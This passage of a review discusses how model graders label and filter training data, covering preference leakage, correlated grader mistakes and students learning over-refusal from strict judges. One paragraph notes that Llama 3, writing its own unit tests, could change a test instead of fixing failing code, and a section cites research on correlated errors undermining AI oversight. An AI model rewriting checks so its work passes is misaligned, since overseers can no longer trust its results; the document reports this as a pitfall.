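The source of a question is a label that takes even less work to obtain, and in OpenThoughts it mattered more than any filter. Training on random questions from the best of 27 code sources gave an average score of 38.8, compared with 33.4 for the middle-ranked source and 21.6 for the worst. Mixing in more sources didn't help. Training on questions from the two best code sources gave a score of 41.3, while the same number of questions spread over the top 16 gave 36.4.

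You can't tell from a source's name whether it is good, though. The best code sources included puzzles that people had posted online and a large synthetic collection, and Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of source worked. They had to train a student on each source to find out whether it was good. This takes a lot of compute, but the result applies to every question in the source, and there may be millions.

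### Checking the answers didn't help

Guha and colleagues also tested whether a grader could improve the data by removing bad answers. They generated 63,200 answers for each subject, so that every filter could discard half and still leave 31,600. For one filter, GPT-4o-mini read each question and answer and decided whether the answer was correct:

| | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
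| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| All 63,200 answers | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |

The grader's choice was slightly better than a random half for code and worse for the other two. Keeping every answer was at least as good as almost any filter, although it meant training on twice as many examples. The team therefore dropped answer filtering from its final method.

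This result may be due more to the grader than to the idea itself. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, had no answer key and is much weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the answers. It may have rejected correct solutions that it couldn't verify, probably those to the hardest questions. A grader stronger than the model it checks might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

### Multimodal data

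Results with images give filters even less support. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, collected about 103,000 questions, most of them with images. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote several solutions to each, and the team kept only those with correct final answers, which left about 583,000 examples. They then tried two filters before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One removed very short solutions. The other used difficulty, estimated from how often the sampled solutions had been correct:

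| Training data | Average over three tests |
|---|---|
| No filter | 55.2 |
| Length filter | 54.2 |
| Difficulty filter | 51.3 |

The team concludes that filtering removes useful variety. But the filtered sets were also smaller, and the team didn't compare them with random sets of the same size. The student's score rose with the amount of data, from 50.5 with one solution per question to 52.7 with two and 55.2 with eight. If the difficulty filter removed more than half of the data, the loss of examples could explain its whole effect. The experiment shows that filtering didn't help when the team had enough compute to train on everything, but it doesn't show whether the filter chose better examples than random selection would have.

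Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested the order of questions in reinforcement learning. They measured difficulty by the success rate of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and ordered the questions from easy to hard. This curriculum did worse than mixed order in both comparisons they report (52.5 against 54.3, and 47.0 against 49.2). Each training set contained the same questions, so missing data can't be the reason. These results may be compatible with the AdaCuRL experiments, in which a curriculum that adapts to the student produced gains but a fixed easy-to-hard schedule produced only a small gain.

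For quality labels, the best recent comparison with random choice is Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DOSE*. They selected 20% of the 665,000 examples normally used to teach LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, to follow instructions. A student trained on a random 20% kept 94.5% of the performance of one trained on everything. Wu and colleagues then compared eight ways of selecting examples without first training on the full set:

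| Method | Share of full-data performance |
|---|---|
| DOSE | 96.0% |
| D2-Pruning (balances difficulty and variety) | 94.8% |
| Random choice | 94.5% |
| Self-Sup (distance from typical examples) | 93.4% |
| SemDeDup (removes near-duplicates) | 92.6% |
| EL2N (size of the model's errors) | 92.0% |
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 91.6% |
| CLIPScore (match between image and text) | 91.2% |
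| Self-Filter (a filter trained with the student) | 90.9% |

Random choice beat six of the eight methods. Two other methods did better than DOSE, with 97.4% and 98.6%, but they require a training pass over the full dataset before selecting any data, which cancels much of the reduction in computation.

DOSE uses Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023, as a grader. The model is given the text of each example without the image and asked whether the example would be informative for training. The quality score is the probability it gives to "yes". DOSE combines this score with CLIPScore, which did worse than random choice on its own.

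DOSE's advantage over random choice is only 1.5 percentage points, but it is consistent. DOSE scored higher on eight of the nine tests and tied on the other. On a separate set of mathematics questions with images, it led random choice by 0.1 points when both used 5% of the data, 2.2 points at 20% and 0.8 points at 40%. A stronger grader might widen the gap, particularly one that receives the image as input.

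### Why random choice is hard to beat

Part of the reason is that most labels are only weakly correlated with how useful an example is. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the examples, and that both the scores and the examples' true usefulness follow a bell curve. The chosen examples will score, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, but their true usefulness will be above the mean by only 1.4 times the correlation between score and usefulness. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.42 standard deviations, less than a third of the gain from a perfect label.

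The small gain can then disappear because the chosen examples are too alike. A grader that favours long, tidy explanations will select many of them and leave out the short questions about reading a sign or counting objects, which the student also needs. A random sample keeps roughly the same mix of tasks as the full dataset.

Wu and colleagues saw this effect in their own data. Training on examples with high quality scores worked better than training on those with low scores, so the scores carried information. But when the team kept 40% of the data, a random selection beat the highest-scoring examples on several tests. DOSE therefore draws examples at random, with better odds for those that score well, instead of taking only the top scorers, so unusual examples can still be chosen. A developer who already has a grader's scores can make the same change at no extra cost.

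Variety in the training data isn't always worth keeping, as the OpenThoughts result on mixing sources shows. The OpenThoughts student model was trained to reason through contest-style problems, while LLaVA-1.5 was trained on many visual tasks at once, so strict selection is probably safer when the goal is narrow.

### What the labels cost

Labelling 100,000 image questions shows how the costs compare. Say each question with its image takes 1,000 tokens to read, the rating instructions add 500, a rating takes 50 tokens to write, and an attempt takes 2,000. Prices differ between providers and change often, so the table uses round figures for illustration. The large grader costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and the small model costs $0.10 and $0.50:

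| Label | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost nothing |
| Length of one answer by the small model | 100,000 | 100 million | 200 million | $110 |
| One rating by the large grader | 100,000 | 150 million | 5 million | $875 |
| 16 attempts by the small model | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion | $1,760 |
| Image masking, 100 attempts by the small model | 10 million | 10 billion | 20 billion | $11,000 |

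On these figures, a rating costs half as much as 16 attempts, but ratings could easily become the more expensive option. If the grader writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, as many current models do by default, the ratings cost $3,375, nearly twice as much as the attempts. Counting successes is also cheaper if the student writes only 500 tokens per attempt, since 16 attempts per question then cost $560.

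Using a large model for the attempts costs much more. Guha and colleagues paid about $300 in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1 to answer 31,600 questions, just under one cent per answer. At that price, 16 attempts at each of 100,000 questions would cost about $15,000.

These sums leave out the training runs needed to test whether a label works. A test takes at least two runs, one on the selected examples and one on a random set of the same size, and preferably several of each. In OpenThoughts, random sets from what seems to be the same mathematics source gave results that differed by almost three points, which is more than many of the gains developers report for their labels.

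## When does the grading become circular?

The final test must be independent of the grader for a training run to show whether a label works. Grading is circular when developers test a label only against something that shares its source of error. Suppose the grader misreads the faint 35° in the circle question as 85°. It will accept 170° as the angle AOC, because 170 is twice 85. The check will pass if the developer asks the same model again, or another model that misreads the diagram in the same way. The answer key, which gives 70°, would expose the mistake, unless the grader also wrote the key.

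By this definition, self-grading isn't always circular. When a student attempts a question eight times and a program counts the successes, the student is in effect labelling its own training data, but the answer key determines what counts as a success. Using a different model as the grader doesn't always prevent circularity, since models from two companies can make the same mistake.

Circularity can arise in three ways:

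| Loop | Steps |
|---|---|
| Grading its own writing | A model writes examples → the same model scores them → the student trains on the high scorers |
| Choosing data for a successor | A model scores a pool of data → its successor trains on the high scorers → the successor scores the next pool |
| Judging its own student | A model writes or chooses the data → the student trains on it → the same model, or a relative, judges the student |

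### Models that grade their own writing

GPT-4o graded its own work when it labelled the difficulty of programming problems it had written. This kind of self-grading can also repeat over several rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a vision-language judge that trains on pairs of answers it generated. Over four rounds, the share of generated data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%. That rise could mean that the judge was improving, or only that it agreed with itself more often. Telling the two apart required separate benchmarks, and on one of them the judge ended up comparable with Claude 3.5.

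*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, combines self-grading with an answer check, which limits the circularity but doesn't remove it. A copy of the model compares each attempt's reasoning with that of the others, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The method adds the average to the reward for the final answer, with equal weight. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong attempt whose reasoning wins every comparison gets the same total as a right attempt whose reasoning loses every one.

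### Models that choose data for their successors

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used Llama 3 to clean the model's own fine-tuning data, most of which was model-generated. A version of Llama 3 rated general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale. Only the top score counted as high quality. A reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, also scored the examples. The two models' ratings often differed, and Meta kept an example if either model rated it as high quality.

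To measure difficulty, the team had Llama 3 70B list the intentions in each prompt, on the theory that more intentions make a request more complex. Llama 3 also rated the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale. The team then grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality times difficulty, and worked down the list, skipping anything too similar to an example it had already kept. Llama's scores therefore helped determine which of several near-duplicates stayed in the training set.

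For some of the coding data, earlier versions of Llama 3 graded each example, with one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only examples that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until the Llama judge passed them. The benchmarks had exposed the problem without relying on Llama's grades, but the team still used those grades to decide when the revised answers were good enough.

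The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on its own generated data and sometimes got worse. The team then ran the generated code and kept only dialogues in which the solution passed every check, including unit tests. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them. But Llama also wrote the unit tests, and after a failure it could change the test instead of the code. Running a program reliably catches crashes, but if Llama misinterpreted the problem, the solution and the test could contain the same error.

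Meta described a similar method more recently in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced a family of multimodal models. Meta reports removing more than half of its fine-tuning data after Llama models tagged it as easy, and removing 95% for the largest model in the family. It credits the harder data with a large improvement, but the announcement doesn't compare this selection with a random one of the same size.

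Alibaba's Qwen team did much the same for Qwen3, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to drop questions that were hard to verify or that the model could already answer without written reasoning (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). For the multimodal version, the team screened questions with Qwen2.5-VL and answers with reward models derived from the same series (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

How circular the grading is depends on how the laboratory tests the successor model. Benchmarks with answer keys would reveal a loss of mathematical ability but little about a drift in tone, another quality Llama 3 scored.

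### Models that judge their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem in its title as a judge giving a student model inflated scores because the judge is the same as, or related to, the model that generated the student's training data. The student picks up habits such as style and formatting from that data, and the judge scores those habits higher.

The generator and the judge can be related by being the same model, by one inheriting from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or by belonging to the same family, such as GPT.

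In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, using versions without instruction training so that no other model's answers had already shaped them. The models that had written the training answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions.

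The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge likes its own student than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is (60 − 50)/50 = 20% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, and the final score is the average of the two. The results were:

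| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the effect is symmetrical, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does, so changing the judge is enough to reverse the result.

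The score measures only how far two judges' preferences differ. The last row therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges, because the score would also be zero if both had the same bias. A high score also doesn't show which of the two judges is closer to what people prefer.

The team then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini data:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
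|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a first student trained on the judge's text and then wrote the training data for a second student. The second student did not train on any of the judge's text, yet almost all of the bias remained.

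Leakage was much weaker when the models didn't write the answers. In one test, all the students first learned from human-written answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini then only chose the better of two responses for further training. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. Choosing between two responses is closer to what a grader does when it labels data, though it is still not the same as rating questions. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

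Style seems to be part of the cause. In a later test with GPT and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing when Li and colleagues tested them, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognition.

Laboratories sometimes use the same model to select training data and to judge the model trained on it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finished model to judge text during a new model's pretraining. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B chose the better continuations for a 1.4-billion-parameter student to learn from, then judged the finished student using the same prompt. The student's win rate against the original model was 86.3%, where 50% would mean no change. Its average on standard tests with answer keys rose only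 from 47.6 to 50.8.

Those two gains aren't directly comparable, because a model can write much better text without knowing more facts. Some evidence also suggests that the improvement doesn't only reflect GPT-OSS's preferences. In Tan and colleagues' safety experiment, a fine-tuned Llama judge supplied the training signal instead, and the student still had a 73.6% win rate on ordinary text when GPT-OSS judged it. But if GPT-OSS and Llama have similar preferences, that win rate could still be inflated.

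### Why a second grader may not help

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each decide whether 1,000 answers are correct, and each gets 100 wrong. In one case, their mistakes are independent. In the other, all three misjudge the same 80 answers, perhaps because they misread the same faint labels, and each makes another 20 mistakes at random.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
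|---|---|---|
| Each grader is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| All three agree | 730 | 941 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 1 | 80 |
| The majority is wrong | 28 | 81 |

A majority vote removes most of the independent mistakes but few of the shared ones. Graders with shared mistakes also look more reliable, because they agree more often. The problem doesn't show in their verdicts alone, since three independent graders that were each wrong only 2% of the time would also agree on 941 answers. Checking 100 of the unanimous verdicts against a trusted key would turn up about eight or nine mistakes if the graders shared their mistakes, and probably none if their mistakes were independent.

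Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar real models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if they had the same accuracy but made independent mistakes. For example, if two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If their observed agreement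 is 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Judges generally gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because more accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

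Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Better graders may therefore be less useful as checks on each other. A student model may also learn less from the labels of a grader that makes similar mistakes. When small models labelled data for larger ones, the larger ones gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. All of these results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the bias or limited the gains.

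More recent models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier-like model that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text. The judges scored work against written criteria that people had already rated. Seven of the nine sets of ratings, or panels, used mainly ordered levels. The table shows agreement on those seven, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones:

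| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in dialogues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| AI assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
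| Replies written in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven panels. Some of this gap probably comes from noise in the human ratings, because on four panels the judges matched the labels slightly better than individual raters matched one another (last column). The clearest sign of a shared error is in the essays, where 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but none of these judges put more than about 4% of their ratings there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may have lacked conventions that guided the raters.

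They also took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven panels. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%, even allowing for each judge's general tendency to rate high or low. Many of these mistakes were on items that the human raters disagreed about, so some may not be clear errors. Using each company's more expensive model barely changed the result (95%), and combining the judges' verdicts did not reliably improve on the best single judge.

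It can also be hard to tell whether two graders are related. The study included a second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned Qwen model. Decider's training code labels some of the data with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the other judges. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that anyone releasing a dataset name the models that generated, filtered and verified it, which would at least make such links visible.

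### What breaks the loop

An outside check, such as an answer key, a unit test or a set of human labels, can expose mistakes that related graders share, even if it doesn't cover every example. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which trains models to write code for 3D scenes, uses a model with a written rubric to reject defective attempts. The team compared a sample of the model's decisions with double-blind human judgments of the same attempts. About 87% of the attempts the model rejected were defective, and it caught 91% of the defective ones.

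Outside data can also correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues used comparisons labelled by people to check GPT-4's judgments, and found that it wrongly preferred a related student more often than it wrongly preferred the student's rival, by 17.8 percentage points. With a different prompt the gap was 18.3 points, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

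The anchor has to be independent of the grader and relevant to the label. An answer key that the grader wrote is not independent, and neither are tests that it can rewrite after a failure. A correct key for the circle question would show that 170° is wrong, but only the student's own attempts or a training run can test whether the question deserves a difficulty score of 2 or 4 for this student.

Grading by a related model does little harm when its mistakes are random. If the grader rejects a random tenth of the good examples, the student trains on slightly less data with roughly the same mix of topics and difficulty. But if it rejects mostly hard questions, as Llama 3's code filter did, the student gets less practice on them. A closely related model's labels can also work well when answers are checked against a key, which may be why the small Qwen student in the AdaCuRL experiments learned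 almost as much from a larger Qwen model's success rates as from its own.

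## Do the grader's mistakes pass to the student?

A grader's mistakes do more damage if they also change how the student handles questions it never trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 reinforcement learning runs to test whether this happens. Mistakes about single answers mostly affected only the training questions, but mistakes about a whole kind of question also affected how the student handled new ones.

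### The experiment

The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a student with a version of GRPO on 750 questions from one of three trivia collections, and the team then tested the student on about 750 others.

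The simplest grader was an answer key. Five others, the judges, were open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw only the question and the answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also graded without the key. In some runs, the Qwen judge also saw the correct answer.

Yue and Vance also varied how strict the judges were. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer nearly everything. The team therefore raised each judge's cut-off until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted an answer from Llama only if it gave the answer a probability of being correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.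 Most of the answers rejected at this setting were ones the judge rated as probably correct.

### Single answers stay with their questions

To test whether rewarded mistakes spread, the team built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a student to learn. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of its students' wrong answers to the training questions, so the students had learned which wrong answers it would accept. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance. Similarly, each real judge accepted its own student's wrong answers more often than the other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones.

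Correct verdicts hardly spread either. This table shows how many answers per 100 new questions changed during training:

| Trained with | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| The student's own majority answer | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The last grader has no outside knowledge, so its row shows the effect of training alone. The three graders with outside knowledge added a net 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions beyond that.

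The knowledgeable graders also did not clearly teach students when to abstain. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with an untrained one that followed a simple rule. The rule was to sample 32 answers, give the most common one, and abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. When both abstained equally often, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained student on a 100-point scale. Students graded by Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher than the untrained student, and students graded by the judge that was shown the answer scored 1.0 higher, but neither lead is distinguishable from zero. Training still saves compute, because the trained student needs one reply instead of 32.

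Yue and Vance explain that the student answers new questions without the grader, so it can carry over only its own confidence and anything it has learned about kinds of question or forms of answer. Form did carry over, since in all eight runs students gave longer answers to new questions when a grader had rewarded long ones.

### Twelve answers about former states

Seventeen of the 750 training questions from the PopQA collection were about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected eleven of those answers.

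The team then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of the 187 but only 1% of the 65. It still named the capital of Kazakhstan but not that of the Roman Empire, which it had got right in all 32 samples before training.

The other judges had similar effects on Llama at their strictest settings:

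| Judge | Correct former capitals the judge rejects | Known former capitals the student refuses | Correct present-day capitals the judge rejects | Known present-day capitals the student refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 87% | 98% | 14% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 86% | 94% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma-4 | 63% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |

The judges accepted present-day capitals more often than former ones, and the students followed this pattern much more consistently. The OLMo judge rejected nearly half of the correct present-day capitals, but its student still answered almost all of them. The Gemma judge accepted over a third of the former capitals, but its student stopped answering nine in ten of them.

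Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the team used the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, students that abstained equally often refused 50% of the former capitals they had known (Llama) or 19% (Qwen). To isolate the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance copied the Mistral judge's strict rejections and changed only how many of the twelve answers the grader rejected:

| Rejected out of twelve | Former capitals Llama refuses | Former capitals Qwen refuses |
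|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Refusals averaged 5% with all twelve answers accepted and 90% with all twelve rejected. Each condition had only three runs, but the results didn't overlap (0%, 1% and 13% against 79%, 93% and 100%).

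A lenient cut-off reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since real judges were less consistent at this setting. Llama lost an average of 42% of the former capitals under the Qwen judge and 38% under the Mistral judge, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. It lost only 3% under Gemma and 7% under OLMo.

The problem extends beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama students trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained student had almost always got right. The refusal rate was 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

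### Why ordinary test scores missed the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former capitals that Llama could identify. Refusing all 11 would raise its abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss. In the lenient test, the students that lost the former-capitals category abstained slightly less overall than the others (6% against 8%). Their score fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but that drop doesn't show that the problem was with capitals.

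The strict judges also didn't increase total refusals. Their students refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections. The judges did change which questions the students refused, but a developer would see that only by counting refusals for each kind of question.

A majority vote of five judges didn't help because the judges, like the related graders discussed earlier, tended to make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Although the vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, at the strictest setting it rejected ten of Llama's twelve answers, and the student refused 95% of the former capitals. A looser vote would have rejected only four of the twelve, but the team didn't train a student with it.

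### Reasons not to overstate the problem

Better graders caused almost no loss of this kind. Students trained with Sonnet refused none of the former capitals they had known, and those trained with the answer key refused at most 2%. But a grader that can see the correct answer can still cause this loss if it is too strict. When the team tightened that judge until it accepted only 35% of answers, its students also refused many former capitals they had known.

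An answer key that is too narrow can also do harm. On NQ-open, another of the collections, the key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they didn't match its short reference texts. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, so the students learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and in four of six Qwen runs the student ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

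Training had mainly made the students refuse questions they could still answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", students of the four strict judges correctly named 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former capitals they had refused to name.

The student can also do without an outside grader. The team first sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of student and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below training with the real answer key. Its students refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge.

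Self-grading goes wrong when many of the student's samples agree on a wrong answer. On one dataset, TriviaQA, answers that 20 to 25 of the Qwen student's samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded too many wrong answers. The student ended up 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but choosing that threshold takes some labelled questions. Students graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than the self-graded ones, so a strong grader is still worth having if the developer can afford it.

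All these results come from short factual questions without images, and from training that kept students close to their original behaviour. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar pattern in requests for longer answers. The judges' rejections there weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the team couldn't test whether a loss would spread.

### From graded answers to difficulty labels

The judges in Yue and Vance's study scored answers. The study did not test difficulty graders, which determine which questions the student sees. A difficulty grader's mistakes probably also do the most harm when they fall on one kind of question, but the harm would take a different form.

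Suppose a developer has 10,000 image questions, of which 1,000 are about charts. The student never solves a fifth of each kind, and the developer wants to drop those. The grader reads charts badly and calls most of them too hard:

| | Charts | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Questions the student never solves | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
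| Questions the grader calls too hard | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Questions left for training | 100 | 7,900 | 8,000 |

The grader removes exactly the right number of questions, so its mistakes don't show up in the total. But chart questions fall from 10% of the training set to just over 1%, and the student could sometimes solve at least 700 of the discarded ones. Dropping 2,000 questions at random would have left about 800 chart questions.

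The problem might not show in the final score either. Suppose the student gets 40% of chart questions right instead of the 60% it could have reached with practice. If charts make up 5% of the test, the overall score is only 1 point lower, which is less than the standard error of a 500-question test. Further training won't correct the labels, because discarded questions get no new attempts.

The student in this example would lack practice with chart questions. It wouldn't learn to refuse them, since nothing penalises it for answering. The lack of practice could be harder to repair than the loss of the capitals, because the student has no hidden skill that blocking a refusal would recover.

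Published filters can make this kind of mistake. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a text-only pipeline in which a weak and a strong model each attempt every question 16 times. The pipeline drops questions the strong model always fails, because they are often ambiguous, mislabelled or otherwise unsuitable. This is sensible when the failures are scattered, but if the strong model lacks a particular skill, the pipeline will drop every question that needs it, even the sound ones.

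The pipeline is also stricter with science, where answers are harder to check. It keeps a science question only if the strong model's success rate is at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's. If the strong model solves a question in 12 of 16 attempts and the weak model in 5 of 16, the gap is 0.44 and the pipeline drops the question, though the rule for some other subjects would keep it.

### Do filters really remove whole categories?

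The most direct evidence comes from text for pretraining. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained models with one billion parameters on web pages chosen in different ways. One method used the FineWeb-Edu scorer, which rates educational value. Another used the same scorer but first set a quota for each topic and format, such as tutorials about hobbies, and then picked the highest-scoring pages within each:

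| Test | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu scorer | Scorer with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 |

The scorer improved the model's exam results and overall average but made it slightly worse at everyday and social reasoning. Quotas recovered most or all of these losses. The team had tuned the quotas for MMLU and HellaSwag, but not for PIQA or Social IQa. This tuning probably explains part of the large HellaSwag gain.

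Wettig and colleagues also found that copying only the mix of topics and formats the scorer selected, without using its scores for individual pages, kept up to 84% of the scorer's benefit. Much of the scorer's apparent judgement of quality is therefore a preference for certain topics and formats.

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, a collection whose filter favours conversational explanations. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU (37.5 against 35.5) and worse on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (36.2 against 40.1). Models trained on a mixture of the two collections scored close to the better of the two on most tests.

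Quotas can protect categories in reinforcement learning too. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a pipeline in which combinatorics originally made up half of the mathematics questions. The team filtered the questions by success rate, then sampled equally from combinatorics, algebra, geometry and number theory.

### Dialect and style

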